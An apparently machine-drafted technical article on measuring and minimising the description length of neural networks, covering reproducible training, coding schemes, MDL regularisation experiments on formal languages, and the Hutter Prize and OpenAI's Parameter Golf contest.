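The recipe describes the exact weights only if running it again reproduces them bit for bit, and with ordinary training it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run.

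*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network with nondeterministic operations produced 1,000 different sets of weights. A deterministic version of the operation took 0.48 seconds per run instead of 0.18. Small differences can also grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

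Deterministic settings make training reproducible only on the same type of processor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that training on different types can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions. Rerunning an ordinary recipe may therefore reproduce a model's accuracy but not the function it computes, let alone its weights. To produce the exact weights, the program would also need a record of the order in which numbers were added during training, which developers don't normally keep.

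Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters in a way that different machines can reproduce exactly, so its code, seed and data form a program that outputs the weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and fixes how each multiplication and addition is rounded. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics processors already do so. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. Anyone can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published one. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues rely on many people each checking a few steps.

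### A recipe without the data

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to leave most of the data out of the message. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network, the student. Alice also has a teacher, which she typically trains on real data. At each step:

1. Alice and Bob use a shared seed to generate the same list of candidate batches from the student.
2. Alice picks a batch by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends its number on the list.
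3. Both train the student on that batch.

Bob ends up with the trained student without receiving the teacher or the real data. The number of bits Alice sends at each step is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is zero when they agree. Suppose the teacher gives one symbol a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the student gives each 50%. A prequential code takes 1 bit for each symbol drawn from the teacher, and the new code takes about 0.53. Once the student matches the teacher, the prequential code still takes 0.47 bits per symbol because it has to encode which symbol came up, while the new code takes almost nothing beyond a small overhead for each batch.

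For networks with 100 million parameters trained on text and images, the code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude below that of prequential coding. For language models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter. SmolLM3 was trained on over 2,600 tokens per parameter, so this figure may not apply to it. The code for reaching a fixed loss became shorter as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, which is a direct counterexample to treating parameter count as a measure of complexity.

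The code describes the student, not the teacher, so an existing model must first be distilled into a copy that may behave differently. The code also gets longer with every training step, even if later steps erase what the student learned in earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of the messages without producing them. A step that takes 100 bits to encode could require Alice to examine about 10³⁰ candidates. She can save time by splitting the batch into smaller pieces, but this makes the message longer.

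### Why no program can find the minimum

Suppose a program of a million bits could calculate K(x) for any string x. We could add a short loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least 2 million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs shorter than 2 million bits. If the loop takes 1,000 bits, the whole program takes 1,001,000 bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than 2 million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a calculator of any length, because we can replace 2 million with a larger number by adding only a few digits to the program. The argument is a version of the Berry paradox, in which the nine-word phrase "the smallest number not nameable in under ten words" seems to name that very number.

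Trying every shorter program doesn't work either, because some programs run forever and there is no general method for identifying which ones. We can run them all side by side and keep the shortest one that has printed x so far. Its length eventually falls to K(x), but we can't tell in general when this has happened.

Anyone can prove that a model is simple by giving a short program that produces it, but there is no general way to prove that a model is complex. Gregory Chaitin proved a precise version of the second claim with a similar argument about proofs. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string has a complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines. If that is right, no such proof can show that a particular 16-gigabyte weight file needs a program of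 even 10,000 bits, though almost all files of that size need one nearly as long as the file itself.

The counting argument remains useful when the source is known to be random, as with the coin flips in the dead units. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies and Morris and colleagues' random strings gave lower bounds on what networks had stored. But if software generated those datasets from a seed, as is usual, a short program can reproduce each dataset, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The capacity results still hold for a network that has no practical way of finding the seed.

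The same one-sidedness affects the prequential regret. Finzi and colleagues point out that it is the difference between two upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexities, so it needn't be an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved their bound for the length of the weights in a different code, the one built from the training procedure.

### Charging for time

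Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = minimum of (length of p + log₂ of the number of steps p takes to output x)

This measure is computable. A program that contains x and prints it gives an upper bound, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time could give a lower value, so a search can in principle check them all. But the number of programs to try grows exponentially with the bound, so nobody could complete the search for a weight file of 128 billion bits.

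The penalty for time is also very small. Even 10²⁴ steps add only 80 bits, compared with 8 million for a megabyte of code, so AlphaZero's weights remain about as simple as before. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which has a similar purpose, gives a program a lower probability the longer it is and the longer it takes to run.

Finzi and colleagues set a hard limit on time instead. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to data within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

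program length + expected bits for the data

The chosen program is the first part of a two-part code and must run within a time limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed has low Kolmogorov complexity, even under a time limit, because a program containing the seed can produce it quickly. But a time-limited program that has to predict outputs for all seeds can do little better than guess. Assuming that secure generators exist, the time-bounded entropy is therefore nearly maximal and the epiplexity is close to constant.

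They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

| Rule | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low |
| 30 | high | low |
| 54 | medium | high |

The cellular automaton rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short. Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, and rule 30 produces output that is effectively noise to the model. Rule 54 produces recognisable shapes that move and collide, and a model can learn how they behave.

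In another experiment with rule 54, the measured epiplexity rose with the computing budget and then suddenly fell. At low budgets, the best model predicted the final state directly and needed more knowledge about shapes and collisions as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate states did better, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The length of the simplest good model of the same data therefore depended on the budget, so any penalty based on program length has to specify how much computation the program may use.

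Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity of equally large collections of text, chess games and small images. Text had the most and images the least, with over 99% of the information in the images counting as random. The researchers based these estimates on networks they could train, not on a search over all programs, so a shorter program may exist. The proven results are much weaker. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some data have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with their length, but logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth the researchers estimate for real text.

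### Kilobytes to adapt a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program has to be if it can use the weights of a pretrained model without counting them toward its length. They tested SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3, both open models. The tasks were grade-school maths problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions that software can check, such as avoiding commas. Their programs contained a prompt, a set of training examples, or a small set of additional weights. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples.

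| Model and task | Before | After | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, maths | at most 29.6% | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3 32B, maths | at most 29.6% | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 KB) |
| Olmo3 7B, translation | 22.63 | 34.43 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the Python script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits without the prompt. If the 545-byte program was one of these, its prompt took only 654 bits.

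Some results needed much longer programs. On the maths problems, SmolLM3 kept improving up to about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its weights, and Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits for its best score. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. However, that post-training had included the training data for the maths and instruction tasks, which may explain part of the effect.

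A few kilobytes are enough because the weights already contain nearly everything. Olmo3 7B's best maths score was 67.6% with its pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones. If the model weren't supplied, the program would have to include the weights or some other way of solving the problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't estimate the length of the shortest program that works without the model, so they couldn't calculate how much information about a task the weights contain. They suggest that this quantity would help in judging whether to release weights openly. If the weights hardly shorten the program for a dangerous task, releasing them doesn't make the task easier.

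The length of a description also depends heavily on its form. One existing method stores the changes from fine-tuning at about 1 bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The whole maths training set takes about 30 million bits. A description made up of the data and instructions for repeating the fine-tuning is therefore about a hundred times shorter than one that lists the changes.

All these lengths exclude the Python libraries, which the researchers treat as part of the machine. They acknowledge that the rule "could be abused" by putting the whole program into a library, and say they didn't do so. Such a library would work like the tailor-made language discussed earlier, and any developer could install it.

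### What practical estimators measure

For any compression program, the size of the compressed file plus the decompressor is an upper bound on K. Zip cut the weight files of all three models by about 20%, probably because most weights are small numbers of similar size, which makes some of their bits predictable. Zip doesn't search for a short program that produces the file, such as a training program, so it would not shrink a gigabyte of pseudorandom numbers even if a one-page program had generated them.

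Some researchers try to get closer to K by running huge numbers of very small Turing machines, the idealised computers in the theory, and counting how often each pattern appears as output. A pattern that appears with frequency f gets a complexity of −log₂ f. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses tables of these values that stop at blocks of 4 by 4 bits. The block decomposition method cuts larger objects into such blocks. For each distinct block, it adds to the total the block's table value and the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs.

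That formula doesn't record where the blocks go. A billion random bits make 62.5 million blocks, but only 65,536 different blocks exist, so each occurs about 950 times. Even at a generous 100 bits per distinct block, plus 10 for the count, the total is about 7 million bits. A real description would almost certainly need about a billion, so the score is not the length of any description that could reproduce the data. When every possible block occurs, the table values add up to the same total for every file, so the Turing machines no longer affect the comparison. Scores then differ only because of the counts, which reflect how evenly the blocks occur.

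Bakhtiarifard and colleagues agree that the older method doesn't scale to modern networks. Their method rounds the weights to whole numbers and applies the tables to each binary digit separately, starting with the most significant. The resulting score fell as networks learned, rose when they overfitted, and correlated with performance on new data. Most of the structure was in the leading digits, which could help engineers decide how many digits to keep.

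These findings about regularities in weight files are useful, but treating digits separately doesn't restore the order of the blocks. Swapping two hidden units can also change the score without changing the function. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that if the structure doesn't show up within a 4-by-4 block, it is hard to tell a complex object from a simple one that looks complex.

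## Training networks to have short descriptions

The codes so far measure networks that are already trained. A developer can also train a network to minimize the two-part code length L(M) + L(D | M), the bits for the network plus the bits for the training data given the network.

If training this way produces a bad network, either the penalty is wrong and gives the bad network a lower total than a good one, or the search failed to find a good network with a lower total. A better optimiser would fix a failed search but make a wrong penalty more harmful. Researchers can tell which happened by building a good network by hand and calculating its total. The search failed if that total is lower than the trained network's, and the penalty is wrong if it is higher.

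### Why the exact length has no useful gradient

Ordinary training calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss. This method can't minimize an exact code length, because the length has no usable slope. Suppose a code stores each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, but 0.1001 is 1001/10000, which takes many more bits. There are long fractions arbitrarily close to every short one, so the code length jumps up and down as the weight moves. The number of units in a network has no usable slope either, because it changes only in whole steps.

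Evolutionary search avoids the problem because it needs only the totals. It makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better.

Another option is to replace the description length with a smooth quantity that usually rises and falls with it. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses soft gates and a relaxed count of the parts in use, and describes the result as a penalty motivated by MDL, not a complete code. *Float8@2bits* (2026) uses the sum of absolute values as a substitute for the entropy of the rounded weights, which is the average number of bits per weight that a well-fitted code needs. A substitute like this can be evaded when training lowers it without shortening the actual description.

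With a mixture prior, the penalty is still the length of a real code, and it varies smoothly. As in Hinton and van Camp's experiment, the weights are noisy, but the prior consists of several bell curves, which training can move and narrow. If the weights gather at a few values, training can center a narrow curve on each, and the number of bits per weight falls to the entropy of those values. For example, 1,000 weights of which 900 are 0, 50 are 1 and 50 are −1 take about 569 bits. Alice also has to send the positions, widths and shares of the curves, and Shaw and colleagues include those bits in their definition of such a code.

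### Starting from a perfect network

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared the exact code length with the sum of absolute weights (L1), the sum of squared weights (L2) and no penalty. The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules:

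- **aⁿbⁿ:** some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.
- **aⁿbⁿcⁿ:** the same, followed by equally many c's.
- **Dyck-1:** correctly matched parentheses.
- **Dyck-2:** correctly matched parentheses and square brackets.
- **Arithmetic:** nested sums of ones, such as ((1+1)+1).
- **Toy English:** sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

The networks were recurrent: they read one symbol at a time and carried an internal state forward. For each language, the researchers had a "golden" network whose predictions matched the true probabilities of the next symbol. They had built some of these by hand and taken others from earlier searches. Their encoding of a network lists the number of units, each unit's type, activation function and bias, and the connections, with each weight written as a sign, a numerator and a denominator.

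In the first experiment, the search started with one golden network among random ones. It repeatedly picked two networks, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the worse one. A change could add or remove a unit or connection, alter a weight or bias, or swap an activation function. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours. The researchers then tested the winner on every string up to a length limit, weighted by its true probability. The last four columns show how many per cent more bits the winner needed than a perfect predictor:

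| Language | Golden network, bits | MDL winner, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

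(The negative figure is possible because the test set leaves out long strings. Abudy and colleagues don't count it as better than perfect.)

Training under the other objectives led away from a perfect network because a finite sample never exactly matches the true frequencies, and a network can save bits by fitting the chance deviations. On aⁿbⁿ, the network selected under L1 saved 34 bits on the training strings, but its description grew from 139 to 460 bits, which increases the total length that MDL minimizes. L1 penalizes only the size of the weights, so the longer description barely affected its penalty.

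The larger percentages depend on the value the researchers substituted for zero probabilities. Many of the losing networks gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur, which makes the true gap infinite. The researchers replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to about 33 bits.

In the second experiment, every network started as a copy of the golden network, and the search could change only weights and biases. With MDL, the networks stayed within 0.8% of perfect on all six languages. On Toy English, they ended up 39.3% off with L2 and 38.4% off with no penalty. But on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, they stayed within 0.2% of perfect with every method. The large L2 gaps on those two languages in the first experiment therefore depended on the search being able to change the architecture.

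The third experiment used gradient descent, so it had to leave out MDL. It covered the three languages for which there was a golden network with smooth activation functions. On Dyck-1, the golden network started 0.8% above the optimum and ended at 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. Some drift is unavoidable with a norm penalty. With unlimited data, the loss is flat at a perfect solution, but the penalty still falls as the weights shrink, so the minimum of their sum is elsewhere. The distance depends on the strength of the penalty, and a weaker one would presumably have done less damage, but Abudy and colleagues report only one strength (λ = 1) and one random seed for this experiment.

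The description of the Dyck-1 network also grew, from 148 bits to about 4,900 when there was no penalty, although its predictions barely changed. Tiny adjustments to the weights had turned short fractions into long ones, so a code for exact fractions greatly overstates what training has added. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), an earlier study of another type of recurrent network, limited this effect by rounding each trained weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000.

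### When the shorter network is worse

MDL did not always choose the right network. In the first experiment, its winners on Dyck-2 and Toy English were 2% worse than the golden networks on test strings, and the search wasn't to blame:

| Language | Golden network + data | MDL winner + data |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 579 + 2,122 = 2,701 bits | 327 + 2,130 = 2,457 bits |
| Toy English | 870 + 2,233 = 3,103 bits | 414 + 2,232 = 2,646 bits |

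The worse network scored better on the objective by hundreds of bits. The golden networks were longer than necessary, but this doesn't explain the Dyck-2 result. In the second experiment, the search found a perfect Dyck-2 network of 490 bits, but its total was still 154 bits higher than that of the best-scoring network, which was imperfect. The perfect network's description was 163 bits longer, and it shortened the encoding of the training strings by only about 9 bits. At that rate, it would need about 19 times as many strings to score better. Marty and colleagues described this effect, in which the shortest message uses a cruder rule when data are scarce.

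The winning network for Toy English fitted the training sentences slightly better than the golden network did, but it gave zero probability to a correct next symbol in the test set. One such case in the training data would have made its total description length infinite.

For each language, the researchers let the search use the special functions that the golden network needed, such as the remainder after division by 3 for Dyck-2 or by 4 for Arithmetic. The description length includes the bits needed to choose a function from this list, but not those needed to specify the list itself. All the penalties were tested with the same list, so the comparison between them is fair, but the lengths would be greater under a code fixed before anyone knew the tasks.

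Every search in these experiments began with a perfect network, so they show which objectives keep a good solution but provide little evidence about whether a search can find one. Abudy and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to learn with MDL succeeded on several languages but failed on Dyck-2 because the search wasn't good enough.

### Norms at fixed precision

Abudy and colleagues argue that a norm penalty fails partly because a small weight can store a lot of information in its digits. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows how much changes when weights have limited precision. He considers looped models built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and restricts their weights to multiples of a fixed step δ within a fixed range.

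Every non-zero weight then has a size of at least δ, so a norm penalty limits the number N of non-zero weights. Each of them needs only a few bits for its value but about log₂ N bits for its position in the network, so describing the whole network takes about N log₂ N bits. Musat also proves the converse, that a program of K bits fits into about K / log₂ K non-zero weights, which is about 50,000 for a program of a million bits. The smallest norm of any such network that computes a given function, measured in units of δ, therefore grows roughly in proportion to K / log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

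This doesn't contradict the experiments on formal languages, where the weights could be any fraction. The theorem describes very complex functions and has little bearing on a choice between networks of 327 and 490 bits. It also applies only to the global minimum, which training may not reach.

### A code that is good for every dataset

A code can be a poor penalty because it has no short codeword for some pattern. If it encodes every layer separately, for instance, the description gets no shorter when a network repeats the same layer 40 times. Shaw and colleagues asked whether a code for transformers could exploit every pattern that a program can.

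Let R be a limit on running time and memory. Among all programs that stay within R, one gives the lowest total of program length plus bits for the labels. A family of codes, one for each R, is asymptotically optimal if there is a constant c such that, for every R and every dataset,

lowest total with the transformer code ≤ lowest total with programs within R + c

As R grows, the right-hand side falls towards the lowest total any program can achieve. By the invariance theorem, the choice of programming language affects only the constant.

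Such a family exists because a transformer can run programs. The proof uses ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. Most of the compiled weights form an interpreter for a universal machine and are the same for every program. The program z sits in extra tokens placed before the input, and additional layers give it more time to run. The code gives these weights a codeword the same length as z. Any program within the limits therefore has a matching transformer whose description is longer than the program by at most a constant.

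This first code gives zero probability to weights that don't come from the compiler, so searching with it would amount to an ordinary search through programs. Shaw and colleagues therefore proved that a mixture prior, which gradient descent can work with, also gives an asymptotically optimal family. Each bit of the program becomes a weight at −1 or +1, and a prior with two narrow curves at those values lets Alice send that weight in 1 bit. One wide curve is less efficient, since the earlier noisy weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 took 1.2 bits and its sign still comes out wrong 2.3% of the time. Positions after the end of the program keep the prior distribution, so they add nothing to the description. The layers share their weights, so a longer running time doesn't add to it either.

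The description length depends heavily on where the program is stored. For a program of 1,000 bits in a transformer with room for a million, a simpler code that sends the program's length and then its bits takes about 1,020 bits plus a constant. When Shaw and colleagues put the program in the transformer's ordinary layers instead, the bound grew with the square of the program's length, so the same program could take on the order of a million bits. A better construction might avoid this quadratic growth.

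The guarantee is limited in practice because the constant may exceed the differences between the models a developer wants to compare. The theorem also applies only to the minimum of the objective, which training may not find.

### What the optimisers found

Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested it on strings of 21 to 40. For comparison, they used ALTA to build a network that reads one digit per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1.

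| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Labels only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built with ALTA | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three were right on every training string. The network that generalised scored better on the objective by a factor of about 3,000, so the search had failed. Alice could have sent the 100,000 labels without any network in 100,000 bits, and the trained network took 28 times as many. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse than Adam, the optimiser used for the results above, and needed 158,000 bits for the labels alone.

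But the result doesn't prove that the penalty is right, because the 870 bits are only an upper limit on the minimum. A shorter network might fit every string of up to 20 digits but fail on longer ones, and a perfect optimiser would then select that network.

Parity is also an unusually hard test. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites many experiments in which transformers failed on longer strings, even when no string had more than 50 of the symbols to be counted. The paper's upper limit on the number of training strings required grows exponentially with that count, so a shortage of data may contribute. The paper also describes a learner that cannot miss a short solution, because it checks every expression up to a given length against the data. For descriptions of 870 bits, it could have to check up to 2⁸⁷⁰ candidates.

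To see what was going wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy four binary digits. Excluding the bits for the prior, a hand-built solution had a total description length of 99 bits and the best trained network had 337. At the strongest penalty they tried, training produced a 3-bit network that got 54% of its answers right. Hinton and van Camp had found a similarly useless network, but theirs did have the shortest description. This one's total was about 2,640 bits, so the search had failed to find the shortest description.

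In the trained network, the curves of the prior had merged into one broad hump, whereas the hand-built solution had several narrow peaks. Shaw and colleagues suggest this collapse as a possible cause. The collapse could sustain itself, since a broad prior doesn't push the weights into clusters, and nothing pulls the prior's curves apart while the weights stay scattered.

### From hundreds of bits to billions

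The winning networks in the formal-language experiments had descriptions of a few hundred bits. *EntroPack* (2026) compresses the 27 billion weights of the language model Qwen3.8-27B to about 4 bits each, or roughly 100 billion bits in total. The compression takes 5.8 seconds, but it starts from weights that are already trained, as does the method in *Float8@2bits*. Such methods can shorten the description of the solution that ordinary training found, but they can't change which solution training finds.

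It is therefore still unknown whether a description-length objective would make a large language model generalise better. The small experiments do not show whether any optimiser can find short solutions at that size, or whether a code that suits bracket matching also suits ordinary text. A disappointing result would also be harder to interpret, because nobody can build a perfect model of English by hand for comparison. A developer could compress an ordinarily trained model and calculate its total description length in the same code. If this were lower than the total for the model trained on the objective, the search must have failed, but a higher total would be inconclusive because a better network with a lower total might still exist.

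## What competitors did when model size was capped

A contest is a hard test of a size limit because entrants benefit from exploiting any gap in the rules. Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress one file. OpenAI's Parameter Golf capped the size of a language model and drew about 2,000 submissions in six weeks.

### The Hutter Prize

Hutter Prize entrants compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and must be able to restore every character. The rules add the size of the compression program to the size of a self-extracting archive. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the latest record listed on the prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, in September 2024, at 110,793,128 bytes.

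The archive includes the decompressor, so an entrant can't shrink the archive by hiding the text in the program. The length of any command-line options also counts toward the size, since an option can carry data. Programs may not read other files or dictionaries, or use the network.

Entrants may still build knowledge into the program, but every byte of it counts toward the total size. When the prize used a file a tenth the size of enwik9, the baseline decompressor took 35,328 bytes. The first winner, Alexander Rhatushnyak, used a 174,616-byte decompressor in September 2006, and his archive was almost 1.4 million bytes shorter than the baseline's. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who funds the prize, explains in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* that he doesn't count parameters instead of bytes because a single parameter could contain all of enwik9 in its digits. The Bayesian information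 criterion would add a penalty of about 15 bits for that parameter.

Hutter points out that a huge neural network can have a short description if it uses a prequential code. The network learns from the text as it decompresses it, so the archive doesn't need to include its weights. The rules make such networks hard to enter by allowing only 10 GB of memory, about 49 hours on one core of the test machine, and no graphics processors. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file but ranks entries without regard to speed or memory. According to the gwern.net essay *hutter prize*, Fabrice Bellard reported in 2021 that a transformer with 56 million parameters, running on one graphics processor, had beaten the strong conventional compressor CMIX on that benchmark.

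The resource limits were vague at first. Mahoney (2006) described a controversy over who had won, which arose because the rules of his benchmark required only "reasonable" resource use. One entry that August beat the baseline by 1.5% but needed 1,650 MB of memory, and the prize's list of submissions records it as a failure for that reason.

### Sixteen million bytes and ten minutes

Parameter Golf ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. The training script and compressed weights could total at most 16,000,000 bytes. Entrants had ten minutes to train on eight H100 data-centre graphics processors and another ten for evaluation. The score was bits per byte on web text held out from training.

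According to a copy of the contest's FAQ on Mintlify, entrants could use training data during evaluation only if it fitted under the cap. They could tune settings beforehand, but not run thousands of random seeds and submit the luckiest result without disclosing it. The cap didn't cover the software libraries already installed on the machine.

A size cap does not penalize bytes below the limit, so entrants had a strong incentive to use all of them. In the Hutter Prize, by contrast, each extra byte of program makes the score a byte worse.

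OpenAI's baseline, a nine-layer model with 8-bit weights, scored 1.2244. By the deadline the best verified score was 1.058, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar calculate as an improvement of 13.6%. OpenAI accepted one more entry afterwards, which scored 1.0565 according to leon2k2k2k's blog post about the contest.

Part of the improvement came from evaluating the same model differently. The baseline script cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each one separately, so the first tokens of a block had almost no context. Entrants instead moved a window through the text in steps of 64 tokens, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. This took 16 times as many passes through the model and lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the total improvement.

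### More weights in the same bytes

Sixteen million bytes can hold 16 million 8-bit weights or about 21 million 6-bit ones. Entrants used 6-bit weights in 968 submissions. Switching from 8-bit weights freed about 4 million bytes, enough for two more layers and a wider network.

Rounding a finished model's weights to 6 bits makes its predictions worse, so many entrants simulated the rounding during training to let the network adapt. Others used GPTQ, which compensates for each rounding error by adjusting the weights in the same layer that it has not yet rounded. Some then used about 30,000 bytes to store an approximate record of the remaining errors. General-purpose compression programs shrank the result further. *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* (Idan3011, 2026) fitted 25.3 million parameters and the code into 14.9 million bytes, or about 4.7 bits per parameter.

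Using fewer bits per weight helped only up to a point. Submissions with 1-bit weights had worse average scores than the rest, as did those whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1.

All these methods use shorter descriptions to make room for a larger network. If the cap had been on the number of parameters, entrants would have done the opposite, since they could have stored each weight in 32 bits but couldn't have added more weights.

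### More computation from each weight

Running a layer twice takes no extra bytes. OpenAI credits the participant msisovic with the first accepted leaderboard entry that made repeated layers work. In the final design, a token passed through layers 3 to 5 three times, so 11 stored layers gave 17 steps of computation.

Repetition takes time, which the contest also limited, so entrants trained the ordinary 11-layer network for the first 35% of the ten minutes and then added the loop. The 38 submissions that took the idea to its extreme, using a single shared layer throughout, scored 0.098 worse on average than the others. Weight sharing had done much better in the earlier experiments with looped models, and the short training time may explain some of the difference.

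### Learning from the test text

The cap applied to the file that entrants submitted. It didn't stop a model from changing its weights during evaluation, and hundreds of submissions used this freedom. The version that OpenAI accepted handles one document at a time:

1. The program scores a chunk of the document.
2. It trains a small set of added weights on that chunk.
3. It scores the next chunk with the updated weights, and so on.
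4. At the end of the document, it resets the added weights.

In the final record, the program also paused after a batch of documents to retrain the main weights on everything it had scored. Adaptation took about 480 of the 600 seconds allowed for evaluation.

Training on the test text is legitimate if the model predicts each part before training on it, because this is a prequential code in which Bob starts with the submitted file. The cap therefore limits what the model contains at the start of the test, but its final weights can hold information that was never in the file.

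The contest began without complete rules. As leon2k2k2k recounts, participants worked out four conditions while it was running. Each is something Bob would need in order to decode the text:

| Condition | What would happen without it |
|---|---|
| A token's probability depends only on earlier tokens | Bob would need the token in order to decode it |
| The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1 | There might not be enough codewords of the claimed lengths |
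| The program scores a chunk before training on it | Bob would have to train on text he hasn't received |
| The program scores each token only once | A second score could come from a model that had already seen the answer |

(Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe some of the later methods as adapting to the whole test text before scoring it. That would break the third condition, and leon2k2k2k's more detailed account of the final model has it training only on documents already scored.)

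Bob's position also explains a ruling about capital letters. One entry was disallowed because it converted the text to lower case, which made the text easier to predict but irrecoverably destroyed information. OpenAI accepted another entry, by romeerp, that used lower-case words with special tokens to mark capitals. The model had to predict those tokens too, and Bob could restore the original exactly.

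### Probabilities that don't form a code

On 26 March, RoyiRa (2026) claimed a score of 0.1003 in *Record: PhraseCache + OrderAdaptive N-gram + RegimeTracker*. The neural network alone had scored about 1.127. The apparent gain over that score came largely from tables that counted which tokens had followed the same sequence earlier in the test text. Such counts can be useful because web pages repeat cookie notices and menus, but entrants stored and used them in faulty ways.

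A table with a separate counter for every sequence would be enormous. Entrants used hashing instead, in which a formula converts each sequence into a slot number. Different sequences sometimes get the same slot and share its counter. In a typical program of this kind, scoring a token took three steps:

1. Look up how often the preceding tokens, the context, had occurred.
2. Look up how often that context had occurred with the correct token after it.
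3. Divide the second count by the first, and mix the result with the network's probability.

When tokens share a slot, its counter is too high. The correct token therefore gets too much probability, and so would every other token that shares a slot. The program never looks up the others, so it doesn't detect the excess.

Here is an example with a vocabulary of three tokens. The context has occurred eight times, and other sequences have added two counts each to the slots for B and C:

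| Token | True count | Count in the slot | Claimed probability | Claimed bits | Bits after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | ½ | 1 | 1.58 |
| B | 2 | 4 | ½ | 1 | 1.58 |
| C | 2 | 4 | ½ | 1 | 1.58 |

The program reports one bit whichever token comes next, but the Kraft sum is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5, above the limit of 1. Dividing each probability by 1.5 gives ⅓, which takes 1.58 bits. The true counts would have averaged 1.5 bits if the tokens kept appearing in the same proportions, so the shared slots made the predictions worse even though the reported score improved.

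In the extreme case, every slot is so full that each token gets a probability of 1, so the reported score is zero on any text. The correct score would be 10 bits per token, the same as guessing uniformly among the baseline's 1,024 tokens.

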